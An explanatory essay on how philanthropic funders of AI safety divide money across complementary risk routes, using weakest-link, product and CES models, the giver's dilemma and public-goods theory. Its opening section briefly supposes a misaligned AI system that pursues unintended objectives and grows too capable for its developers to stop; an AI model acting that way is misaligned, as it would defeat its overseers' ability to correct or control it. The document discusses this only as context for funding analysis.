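# Free-riding and coordination among funders of complementary AI safety work

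## What is complementary AI safety work, and who pays for it?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale. It includes laboratory research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, tests of what new systems can do, computer security at the companies that build them, and work on laws and treaties. Companies and governments pay for part of this. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and since only a handful of them give large sums, each one's choices change the situation the others face. This effect is strongest if the parts of the work are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the others more valuable, as a left shoe does for a right shoe.

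### Routes to catastrophe

A route is one way advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, together with the work that aims to block it. Catastrophe covers more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) classifies the ways things could go wrong without estimating their likelihood. Its three endpoints are the death of all humans, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.

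On the misalignment route, an AI system pursues objectives its developers did not intend and becomes capable enough that they cannot stop it. The system need not be hostile or conscious. Researchers work against this by studying how systems acquire their objectives and by building ways to monitor and contain them. On the misuse route, people use AI to cause harm, for example by having it guide the design of a biological weapon. Developers can restrict access and train systems to refuse such requests. On the competition route, a company racing its rivals skips a test or neglects its security, and a dangerous system gets out. Gradual disempowerment can happen without an accident, as institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people have no realistic way to take them back.

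A safeguard on one of these routes can be useless on another. If researchers solved misalignment completely, so that every AI system faithfully carried out its user's wishes, a terrorist's system would carry out the terrorist's wishes. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking an essential step on one pathway can reduce the risk from that pathway, but assessing overall risk also requires looking at the alternatives.

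In a made-up example, there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of ending in one. The chance of escaping all three is 12.5%. A programme that closes one route completely raises that chance to 25%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If other people had already closed the other two routes, the same programme would raise the chance from 50% to 100%, a gain four times as large.

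Overviews differ in how many routes to catastrophe they list. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Others use two or three. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which compares many such lists, describes the categories as "fairly subjective". The choice of categories matters because a funder who wants a balanced portfolio has to balance it across them. If misuse is divided into biological and cyber misuse, for example, an even split across categories gives misuse a larger share of the money.

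### Why complementarity is an assumption

Work on one pathway plausibly gains value from progress on the others, but this claim relies on assumptions about how the risks combine, and measurements are lacking. Sienicki and Sienicki write total risk as a function of the risk on each pathway but leave the function unspecified, because they have neither compatible scores nor an account of how the pathways overlap.

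One objection is that the effect may be small. If each route in the three-route example carries a 2% danger, closing one gains about 1.9 percentage points when the other two are open and 2 points when they are closed. The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar calculation in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Where the chance of surviving one risk was 80%, he found that a small improvement against it did about 24% more for overall survival than an equal improvement against the other risk in his example. He agreed that the effect is modest for risks that humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving. A commenter on *When causes multiply*, an essay on the same forum, argued that diminishing returns within each cause usually matter much more than any multiplying effect between causes, but allowed that multiplying effects are a big deal in areas where a community has strong control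 over the key variables. Philanthropists have something like that control over the number of independent safety researchers, but much less over the total risk.

So the disagreement depends largely on how dangerous the individual routes are. Someone who puts the risk from each at a few percent can treat them as nearly separate problems, but someone who expects several of them to end badly has to accept that making any one route safer is worth less, because the others remain dangerous. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes this point about threats to humanity in general. It argues that calculations overvalue reducing a threat when they ignore background risk, meaning the danger from everything other than the threat under study.

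Another objection is that routes, or at least the work on them, can substitute for each other. *Every point of intervention*, an online essay from December 2025, describes a disaster that happens only if five events, each with a probability of 90%, all occur. Preventing any one of them is enough to prevent the disaster. If the events are independent, the disaster has a probability of about 59%, and cutting one event's probability from 90% to 80% lowers that by about 6.6 points. (The essay warns against reading the 59% as a forecast, since real events of this kind depend on one another.) If another funder has already cut the probability of a second event to 10%, cutting the first event's probability from 90% to 80% lowers the disaster's probability by only about 0.7 points. Here success elsewhere makes a grant less valuable, the opposite of what happened with the three routes.

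Safety researchers rely on something like this when they stack several imperfect protections, so that if one fails, another may hold. They call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that the layers must fail in different circumstances, because techniques that all had the same failure modes would give no more protection than one of them alone.

Both views can be right, at different levels. Several techniques against misalignment may substitute for one another, while all of them together do nothing to stop someone who deliberately misuses AI. Some work also addresses more than one route. An international treaty that halted development of the most advanced systems would make most routes less dangerous, and so lower the value of work on any one of them. Better information security would help on at least two because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note,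 a company that saves money on security could have one of its AI systems leak. How funders should divide complementary work therefore depends on how separate the routes are and on whether each is dangerous enough to matter by itself.

### What the next dollar does

Funders who compare grants usually ask about marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar given to a route or an organization. This can differ sharply from the value of the organization's work as a whole. The next dollar may do more good at a mediocre group in an area where no one else works than at an excellent laboratory that already has all the money it can use. Marginal value generally falls as funding grows, because organizations tend to do their best projects first.

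An organization's room for more funding is how much more money it could spend productively, and this changes over time. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, argued in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organizations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years. A route that funders neglect for several years may then have little room when they turn to it, because nobody has built the organizations that could use the money.

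Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, illustrates the problem with two donors who have $10,000 each and two charities that can each use $10,000 well. If the donors cannot talk to each other and each picks a charity at random, there is a 50% chance that both pick the same one. That charity then gets twice what it can use well and the other gets nothing. This happens because neither donor knows the other's choice, even though neither has misjudged the charities.

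When routes are complementary, other people's spending on one route lowers the marginal value of money there, through diminishing returns, and raises it on the remaining routes. A funder who ignores the others can therefore misjudge the value of a route in two ways. *When causes multiply* explains that money should be split between causes that multiply, whereas if causes add up, it is best spent on whichever does the most per dollar.

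Donors also react to one another's gifts. Suppose a foundation plans to give a laboratory $100,000, then learns that another donor has given it $60,000. If the foundation cuts its grant to $40,000, it has offset the other gift, and the laboratory ends up with the same funding it would have had without that gift. The $60,000 effectively pays for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved, which might be a better project, a worse one, or nothing for years. Offsetting can be partial, and it is harmless when both donors agree about where the spare money should go. When they disagree, the donor who gives first may end up funding the other's second choice.

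A gift can also lead other funders to give more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. For such a group, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that Coefficient advises, to give about a dollar more, so the group gains about two. A donor has to know how other donors will respond to a gift to know what it achieves.

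### Who pays

The donors differ greatly in size and kind. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on Good Ventures' money, is by far the largest according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for public grant proposals. Mid-sized philanthropies give much less. They include Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn. Pooled funds, such as the Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, collect money from several donors and decide together where it goes. Governments also fund this work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, part of it from companies and philanthropies, and American agencies pay for university research. Company foundations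 are newer. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was preparing its first large AI safety grants in 2026. Manifund cautions that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because these funders also give to one another.

Coefficient Giving says that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and that it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It also says that it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of these commitments pay out over several years.

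More money may follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in 2026, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. It is unclear how much of that will go to AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and it is not yet known which causes they will favour. Charities in fields including global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of the money.

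### Too little money and badly spread money

It is hard to say whether the total is large enough. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving called the field profoundly underfunded and estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change was about 20 times as large. This calls for some caution because Coefficient Giving was looking for donors at the time, and its own spending has grown a great deal since. The comparison also doesn't show how much money AI safety could use. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving named staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on its impact.

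Having too little money in total and spreading it badly across routes are separate failures. Suppose it takes $100 million to guard each of three routes well. Funders who divide $150 million evenly have too little money. Funders who have $300 million and put $200 million into misalignment, $100 million into misuse and nothing into the third route have enough, but they leave that route open. More money for any route would help the first group. For the second group, another $50 million for misalignment would do almost nothing, while moving $100 million from misalignment to the third route would solve the problem at no extra cost.

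Funding can be badly spread even when nobody is selfish or careless. *Every point of intervention* argues that people find it easier to coordinate around work that others already do and recognize as worthwhile. Even if everyone ranks the options correctly, the portfolio will then lean towards the top few unless somebody checks where the next dollar would do the most good.

Growth in total funding can relieve a shortage, but it shows little about how the money is distributed, which outsiders have trouble working out. For example, according to Manifund, Coefficient's public grants database does not include its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

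## Why does one funder's best portfolio depend on the others'?

If the value of a grant on one route depends on how far the other routes have got, a funder needs a model of how the routes combine. Economists usually write this as a formula that gives overall safety, S, as a function of the amounts G_j that all funders together spend on each route j. The formula leaves out nearly everything about real projects except their cost, but a funder can use it to calculate exactly where the next dollar should go and how that changes when somebody else makes a grant.

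### Three ways to combine the routes

The simplest formula is the weakest-link case, S = min(G₁, G₂, …). If funders spend $90 million on preventing misalignment and $10 million on preventing misuse, S is $10 million, and another dollar raises S by a dollar if it goes to misuse but not at all if it goes to misalignment. If one route costs twice as much to guard as another, we halve its spending before comparing them. Real problems seldom fit this formula exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, suggest that "weaker-link" goods are more common, where the smallest contribution has the largest effect, the second smallest has somewhat less, and so on.

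The product model multiplies the chances of survival on each route, as in the earlier example of three independent routes. Suppose these chances are 0.9 for misalignment, 0.9 for misuse and 0.5 for competition, so that S is 0.405. A grant that raises survival on the competition route by 0.05 adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405 to S, while the same improvement on misalignment would add only 0.0225. Now suppose another funder stops paying for misalignment work, and survival there halves to 0.45. The competition grant then adds only 0.02025, half as much, although the project is unchanged. An improvement of 0.05 on misalignment still adds 0.0225, so it is now the better choice.

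Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derive the best way to divide a budget in this model, assuming that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount. They define a risk's complacency, measured in dollars, as the current chance of surviving it divided by the gain per dollar. The best plan funds the risk with the lowest complacency until it reaches the level of the next lowest, then divides spending to keep the two level as they rise, and so on until the money runs out. A low chance of survival therefore makes a risk a higher priority. In their example, the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

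Complacency also shows when other people's spending stops mattering. Suppose each of three routes has a 50% chance of survival, and $100 million buys 10 percentage points on misalignment, 9 on misuse and 8 on competition. The complacencies are $500 million, $556 million and $625 million, so the best division of $300 million is about $160 million, $105 million and $35 million. If another funder has already put $160 million into misalignment, that changes what everyone else should do. But suppose survival is already 98% on each route, and $100 million buys 1 point, 0.9 points and 0.8 points. The complacencies are now $9.8 billion, $10.9 billion and $12.3 billion. Misuse should get nothing until misalignment has received over $1 billion, and $200 million is enough to remove the misalignment risk altogether. Funders in that world can simply finish the cheapest job and move on to the next. (Real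 projects have diminishing returns, which would spread the money sooner.)

The third formula covers a range of cases. It is the CES form, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

S = (w₁G₁^ρ + w₂G₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

The weight w_j measures the importance of route j, and ρ, which is at most 1 here, sets how well money on one route substitutes for money on another. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use this form for different people's contributions to one public good. Here the entries are routes, and several funders may have paid into each. The next dollar on route j is worth w_j × (S/G_j)^(1−ρ). If two equally weighted routes have 90 and 10, the next dollar is worth 9^(1−ρ) times as much on the route with 10. The table gives the figures for weights of one half each.

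| ρ | S | Next dollar on the route with 10 | Next dollar on the route with 90 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0 | 30 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 9 |
| −1 | 18 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 81 |
| towards minus infinity (weakest link) | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | unlimited |

At ρ = 0 the formula divides by zero, so the table uses the value it approaches, the square root of 90 × 10. This behaves like the product model if survival rises from zero in proportion to spending. When ρ is zero or less, a route with no money makes S zero whatever the others have. That is too strong, since people may well survive an unfunded route by luck. The product model avoids this by starting each route from its own baseline.

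When the weights are equal, an even split is best for every ρ below 1. The exact value of ρ then matters little for choosing a portfolio, but a lot for how much worse a bad portfolio does. If one route has twice the weight of the other, the best spending ratio is 2^(1/(1−ρ)), which is four to one at ρ = 0.5, two to one at ρ = 0 and about 1.4 to one at ρ = −1. So the stronger the complementarity, the less a funder's view of which route matters most should affect how the money is divided.

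### What a best reply looks like

Suppose Fund A has $60 million, Fund B has $40 million, and three routes (misalignment, misuse and competition) are equally expensive to guard. Both funds care only about the least protected route. A single fund with all the money would put $33.3 million on each route, which is the pooled optimum.

If A gives $30 million to misalignment, $30 million to misuse and nothing to competition, B's best reply is to give $30 million to competition, which brings it level with the other two routes, and split its last $10 million evenly among all three. B ends up giving $33.3 million to competition and $3.3 million to each of the others. If A instead gives $20 million to each route, B's best reply is $13.3 million to each. Every route gets $33.3 million in total in both cases. Someone who looked only at B's grants would take B for a specialist in competition in the first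 case and a generalist in the second, though B's views about the routes are the same in both.

B can reach the pooled optimum only if no route has already received more than its share of that optimum. Suppose A gives $50 million to misalignment, $10 million to misuse and nothing to competition. B's best reply is to give $15 million to misuse and $25 million to competition, which brings both to $25 million. But A has put $16.7 million more into misalignment than the pooled optimum calls for, and B can't take it back.

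### Reaching the pooled optimum without an agreement

Funders will reach the pooled optimum without a contract or anyone in charge if they have the same aims and each has a fixed budget that it will spend on these routes in any case. They must also be able to make grants of any size to any route, see each other's spending, and adjust their own.

1. Take any division of the money in which no single funder can raise S by moving its own grants. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
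2. Suppose this division falls short of the pooled optimum. Then there is a route from which someone could move a dollar to a better use and raise S. (This step relies on diminishing returns. Without them, small moves might all fail while one big rearrangement would succeed.)
3. The dollar on that route belongs to some funder, who is free to move it.
4. That funder wants S to be as high as possible, so it would move the dollar. But then the division in step 1 wasn't one that every funder would leave alone, which is a contradiction. Any division that all the funders would leave alone is therefore the pooled optimum.

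In the weakest-link case, if two routes are tied as the weakest, a dollar for only one of them achieves nothing. The funder has to split the dollar between them, which it can do without help from other funders.

Because the funders share an aim, a change that one makes for its own reasons improves the outcome for all of them, and none has reason to undo it. In the example that B could not fix, A only needs to adjust its grants again. Given B's grants of $15 million and $25 million, A changes its own to $33.3 million, $18.3 million and $8.3 million, which brings all three routes to $33.3 million.

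*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger et al., 2023) proves a related result for donors with Leontief preferences, meaning that each cares about the smallest weighted amount received by any cause on their list. The donors set aside their budgets in advance, so the usual public-goods problem of people keeping their money and letting others pay doesn't arise.

### How the conditions fail

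The pooled optimum fixes the total for each route but not who pays it, so funders who have to choose at the same time can miss it. Suppose A gives $30 million each to misalignment and misuse, expecting B to fund competition, while B expects A to spread its money and so gives $13.3 million to each route. The totals are $43.3 million, $43.3 million and $13.3 million. Each plan would have worked if the other funder had acted as expected, but together they leave the weakest route 60% below its optimal $33.3 million. The loss shrinks as ρ rises. In the CES form, these totals put S about 26% below the optimum at ρ = −1, 12% at ρ = 0 and 6% at ρ = 0.5, with no loss at ρ = 1.

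If both funds had spread their money evenly, there would have been no loss, and neither would have needed to know the other's plans or budget. An even spread is therefore a safe choice for funders who cannot talk to each other, provided they agree about what each route costs to guard. But B then has to know enough about all three routes to choose good projects in each.

Giving every year also helps. If the two funds have the same budgets in the second year, they can put $23.3 million, $23.3 million and $53.3 million into the three routes, which brings each route's two-year total to $66.7 million. The delay still matters, because a route that got little in the first year may not be able to use four times as much in the second.

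Grants that are kept secret or announced late do a different kind of damage. Suppose A has given $30 million each to misalignment and misuse but has announced only the misalignment grant. B sees one route with $30 million and two with nothing, so it gives $20 million to misuse and $20 million to competition. The true totals are $30 million, $50 million and $20 million. The weakest route has $20 million, the same as if A had never made the misuse grant, so that grant achieved nothing, only because B did not know about it. A grant like the one to Resolution, which Coefficient Giving's public database omits, could have this effect, although other large funders may well have heard about it privately. In Brandt and colleagues' work, too, donors can reach an efficient outcome without a central body only if charities disclose what they receive.

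Restrictions on what a funder may support are often harmless. If A's rules allow it to fund only misalignment and misuse, it can still give $30 million to each, and B covers competition. Restrictions become a problem when the money confined to any group of routes exceeds what the pooled optimum would spend on that group. If A had $80 million and B had $20 million, the pooled optimum would put $66.7 million on misalignment and misuse together, but A's rules would force it to spend $80 million there, leaving at most $20 million for competition. If B had the same rules as A, competition would get nothing. One funder's narrow rules do no harm while others are free to work around them, but if all funders avoid political work, for example, none of them can fill that gap.

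Funders may also share an aim but disagree about the facts. Suppose there are two routes and ρ = 0. Fund A thinks misalignment and misuse are equally important and wants each to have $50 million. Fund B thinks misalignment is three times as important and wants a split of $75 million to $25 million. B gives all of its $40 million to misalignment. A then gives $10 million of its $60 million to misalignment and $50 million to misuse, which produces the even split A wanted. B's opinion has not affected the totals, so anything B knew that A did not has gone unused.

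If the budgets are reversed, B gives $60 million to misalignment and A gives $40 million to misuse, and neither gets its preferred split. When two funders disagree about the relative value of two routes, at least one of them will fund only one route. A division of labour between funders can therefore be a sign that they disagree. The arithmetic is the same if the funders have different aims, but sharing evidence can't then resolve the disagreement.

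Some evidence suggests that people misjudge where money is most needed even when they have all the numbers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked American adults to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks, telling them the chance of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. The 783 people in the first experiment spread the money more evenly than was optimal. They responded fairly well to how much a dollar would buy, but gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the wording to emphasize survival. The participants were not grantmakers, who have more practice but must estimate the numbers themselves. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete portfolios side by side, each labelled with its effect on total risk, because comparing projects one at a time hides the way risks multiply.

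The proof also assumes that grants can be any size. If a project achieves nothing below some minimum amount, a funder who sees a gap may be unable to do anything useful about it alone.

### Why funders are not like islanders building a dyke

The classic economic model of weakest links, from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), differs in that each person supplies one link of the chain, and nobody else can supply it for them. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's main example, in which the inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest dyke.

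People gain little by free-riding on Anarchia, because anyone who builds a low dyke gets flooded with everyone else. Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide such goods much less than ordinary public goods, where contributions add up. But the islanders can get stuck with low dykes, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour. Cornes and Hartley show that any common height is therefore an equilibrium, from zero up to the height that the least eager islander would choose. Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the top of this range, since all of them prefer it, and he again put the equilibrium there in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a note correcting one of his diagrams. Cornes and Hartley reply that experiments have not supported the idea that people reliably pick the equilibrium that is best for everyone. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with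 Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when each person alone knows what their own contribution costs them.

Brooks objects that the island is a poor example, because an islander could build a dyke around their own land and ignore the neighbours. Even if this is true of Anarchia, AI safety funders have no similar option, because they cannot protect a private share of the world from a catastrophe.

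Economists have also studied what happens when people can help with each other's links. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared giving money with working directly on the other party's link. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, modeled a rich country and a poor one. Suppose the rich country has 8, the poor one has 2, and each would like to spend half its money on the shared good. The poor country spends only 1, so the rich one has no reason to spend more than 1. If the rich country gives the poor one 1.33, the poor country spends 1.67 and the rich one matches it. Both are better off, so the rich country has reason to give even if it isn't generous. The outcome is the same if the rich country spends the 1.33 directly on the poor country's link, because the poor country then cuts its own spending there from 1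 to 0.33.

According to Lei and colleagues, Vicary and Sandler found that when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the good, cash can leave both better off than help in kind. Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of help on students in New Zealand, using endowments for which theory predicted no difference. But cash worked better when one player had 6.25 and the other 3.75, and help in kind worked better when they had 8.25 and 1.75. When both were available, the richer players preferred to give in kind even when this was not in their interest. The nearest equivalent for a safety funder is the choice between giving money to a smaller funder, which may spend it elsewhere, and paying directly for work on the neglected route. The students were playing for their own earnings, so the result is at most a hint that this choice matters.

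AI safety funders have more freedom than the islanders or the two countries, because any of them can pay for work on any route. The proof relies on this. If the competition route has no money, Fund B can fund it without waiting for anyone else, so funders can't get stuck at zero as the islanders can. But the same freedom can encourage free-riding. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, observe that in-kind transfers basically turn a weakest-link good into one where contributions add up. On Anarchia, a gap in someone's dyke stays open until they close it, whereas a funder who leaves a gap on the competition route may find that someone else has filled it. With fixed budgets that does no harm, because the money saved goes to another route. But a funder that could spend its money outside these routes has a reason to wait for others to fill the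 gap.

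## When do funders who all want safety free-ride on each other?

Charitable funders can free-ride on each other even if they give away all their money. Each has other good uses for its money, so each would rather another funder paid for the work they both want.

### The giver's dilemma

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the simplest case in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she does best to support another charity instead, and the same goes for Bob if he learns of her plans. So neither has a reason to be honest about their plans, and each has a reason to wait for the other to decide.

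Suppose a project needs $10 million, and Funds A and B have $10 million each. Each fund gets 1 point for every million the project receives, up to $10 million. Each also has a second-choice project, which gives it 0.6 points per million and gives the other fund none. If they split the project's cost evenly and spend the rest on their second choices, each scores 13, with 10 points from the shared project and 3 from its second choice. If A spends everything on its second choice and B funds the whole project, A scores 16 and B scores 10.

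Any split of the cost is an equilibrium. A fund that paid a million less than its share would lose 1 point from the project and gain 0.6 from its second choice, and one that paid a million more would be giving money the project can't use. The two scores add up to 26 under every split, so the funds agree that the project should go ahead and disagree only about who pays.

The two funds are at odds because they would spend the leftover money differently, not because either is selfish. If each valued the other's second choice as much as its own, both would score 16 however they divided the bill. If A values B's second choice at s points per million dollars, A's score when it pays $a million is 16 − (0.6 − s) × a. Avoiding the whole bill is then worth 6 points to A if s is 0, 1 point if s is 0.5, and nothing if s is 0.6. Two funders who agree about the routes and differ only over which misuse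 project comes next therefore have little to gain by leaving the bill to each other. They have much more to gain if one would otherwise give to malaria prevention and the other to animal welfare.

Michelle Hutchinson came close to this point in a comment under Karnofsky's post. She wrote that splitting the cost of the first charity is the best outcome only if Alice and Bob each trust their own judgement more than the other's. Otherwise they shouldn't mind who pays for it, and they could pool what they know to pick the next one. She conceded that this assumes similar values, but thought a collaborative attitude could help even if they divided the spare money between two second choices. Alice could fund all of the first charity while Bob gave to both of the others, which would take fewer transactions.

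GiveWell faced the dilemma itself that year, when a donor with similar values told it about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have recommended that others give less, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have had about $7.3 million. Telling GiveWell about the gift could therefore have cancelled its whole effect on SCI's funding, but GiveWell in the end set its target halfway between the two figures.

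### Waiting, and moving first

In the example with two funds, each wants to be the last to commit money to the shared project. If B announces a $10 million grant, A can give everything to its second choice and score 16. So a fund has a motive to keep its grant secret, unlike in the earlier example, where the damage from the unannounced misuse grant was accidental.

A fund can also gain by committing its money elsewhere first. Once A has spent its whole budget on its second choice, B can either fund the whole project and score 10 or leave it unfunded and score 6. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* analyses this kind of first move by people who divide their money between a public good and private spending. If the person who likes the good most gives first, the total may be lower than if both had chosen at the same time. If they bid for the right to go first, the one who values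 the good least wins. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, a laboratory test of Varian's model, found lower totals when people gave in sequence but no advantage for the first mover, because some later givers punished a small first gift by giving less than was in their own interest.

The contest does harm if the funds misjudge each other. Suppose they can't talk and each either pays the whole $10 million or pays nothing. Paying gives a fund 10 points for certain. Holding out gives it 16 if the other pays and 6 if not, so holding out is better if the fund thinks the other is more than 40% likely to pay. In one equilibrium, each fund pays with 40% probability. The project then gets nothing 36% of the time, and 16% of the time both funds pay and $10 million is wasted. Each fund scores 10 on average, the same as if it had paid the whole bill and 3 points less than with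 an even split. Karnofsky's answer was for Alice and Bob to tell each other the truth and pay half each.

Funds can also lose by openly waiting for each other to pay. If each fund loses 1 point for every year of delay, holding out still beats paying the whole bill now as long as the other gives in within six years. If neither gives in by then, the delay has cancelled out anything either could have gained by holding out. Saving money for later causes less conflict if the saver will eventually spend it on routes both funds care about, because both benefit from the savings, though both still lose from the delay.

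### When holding back hurts the one who does it

In the giver's dilemma, A's second choice is worth 0.6 points per million whether or not the shared project goes ahead, but that changes if the two are complements. Suppose Fund A wants misalignment and misuse covered, while Fund B wants misalignment and concentration of power covered. Each has $10 million and judges the outcome by whichever of its two risks gets less funding, so both have Leontief preferences.

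If each fund splits its money evenly and ignores the other, misalignment gets $10 million, the other two routes get $5 million each, and both funds score 5. In equilibrium, each fund gives $3.33 million to misalignment and $6.67 million to its own route, so each of the three routes gets $6.67 million and both funds score 6.67.

Suppose A commits first and gives nothing to misalignment and $10 million to misuse, hoping that B will pay for misalignment. B divides its money evenly between misalignment and concentration of power, because it needs both. Misalignment gets $5 million, and A scores 5 instead of 6.67. If A gives misalignment $2 million, B adds $4 million and A scores 6. B makes up only half of whatever A withholds, and A's extra spending on misuse doesn't raise its score because misalignment is now its weakest route. A's best first move is to give misalignment the $3.33 million it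 would have given anyway.

Brandt and colleagues prove this more generally. If a central body asks donors with Leontief preferences what they value and then tells each what to fund in equilibrium, no donor or group of donors can gain by misstating their preferences or giving less. A donor who gives more does better. For example, if A adds $2 million, funding for each of the three routes rises to $7.33 million, and A's score rises by 10%, the same percentage as total funding.

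This protection against free-riding weakens when complementarity is less than extreme. If the two funds judge by the CES form with equal weights instead of by the worse-funded route, the simultaneous-choice equilibrium is still $6.67 million on each route, but both funds would prefer more for misalignment. At ρ = 0, $10 million for misalignment and $5 million for each of the others gives each fund 7.07. The funds reach this allocation by splitting their money evenly and ignoring each other, the plan that did badly when each judged by its worse-funded route. In equilibrium, A gains as much from its last dollar for misalignment as from its last dollar for misuse, but the dollar for misalignment also helps B, which A has no reason to count.

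A also benefits from committing first and giving less to the shared route. The table shows the outcome when A makes its best first move and B then responds. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| ρ | Misalignment total that would suit both best | Each fund's score there | A's gift to misalignment if it commits first | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards minus infinity (weakest link) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
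| −1 | 8.28 | 6.86 | 1.72 | 6.86 | 5.86 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 13.33 | 7.50 | 0 | 7.29 | 5.00 |

At ρ = −1, A gains about 3% over the simultaneous equilibrium by going first, and B loses 12%. At ρ = 0, A gains 6% and B loses 25%. If both funds commit at once to giving misalignment nothing at ρ = 0, each relying on the other to pay for it, both score zero. Brandt and colleagues give a similar example, in which a donor gains by pretending not to value the shared charity. So complementarity alone doesn't stop funders with different lists of routes from free-riding. It reduces the reward for doing so, but the reward disappears only in the weakest-link case.

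### When the money can go elsewhere

Economists usually study donors who also decide how much to give in total. Suppose two funders have $10 million each, and each measures its success by multiplying the total that both give to AI safety by the amount it has left for a cause of its own. Each gives $3.33 million to safety, for a total of $6.67 million, because giving more would lower its own score if the other's gift stayed the same. If both gave $5 million, each would score 50 (10 × 5) instead of 44.4 (6.67 × 6.67).

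Free-riding gets worse as the number of funders grows. With ten funders, each gives about $0.9 million and safety gets $9.1 million, though all ten would prefer that each gave $5 million and safety got $50 million. This happens because each funder counts everything its own cause loses when it gives to safety, but only its own share of the benefit.

The figures for two funders match those in the previous example at ρ = 0, with the funder's own cause replacing misuse or concentration of power. Setting money aside for AI safety therefore doesn't end free-riding if the funders still prefer different routes, but it does stop them from free-riding by leaving the field.

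Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analyse a general model of this kind. The model has one equilibrium, and a small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged, a result economists call neutrality. In the example with two funders, if B gives A $2 million in the hope of more safety work, A has $12 million and B has $8 million. A then gives $5.33 million to safety and B gives $1.33 million, so the total for safety is still $6.67 million. Each funder also still has $6.67 million left for its own cause.

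Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that neutrality holds only if the transfer stays among people who already contribute and nobody loses more than they were giving. If B hands over $4 million, more than its $3.33 million gift, it stops giving to safety and A gives $7 million, so the total rises slightly.

The same reasoning applies to gifts from outside the group. If a new donor gives $3 million to safety, the two funders each cut their own gifts by $1 million, and safety gains $1 million. With ten funders, an extra dollar from outside adds about 9 cents to safety, and the funders shift the rest to their other causes.

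These predictions are probably too strong for ordinary donors. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute in this kind of model shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and concluded that the model has little if any predictive power for charity. Andreoni later developed a model in which people also get satisfaction, often called a warm glow, from the gift itself, which makes them less willing to cut back when others give. Faias and colleagues also report work by Robert Sugden on donors who feel obliged to match what others give. Their contributions are efficient if they all agree on what each person should give. A foundation that compares grants by their marginal value probably fits the original model better than a household does, because it cuts a grant when somebody else has filled the gap and regards that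 as good practice.

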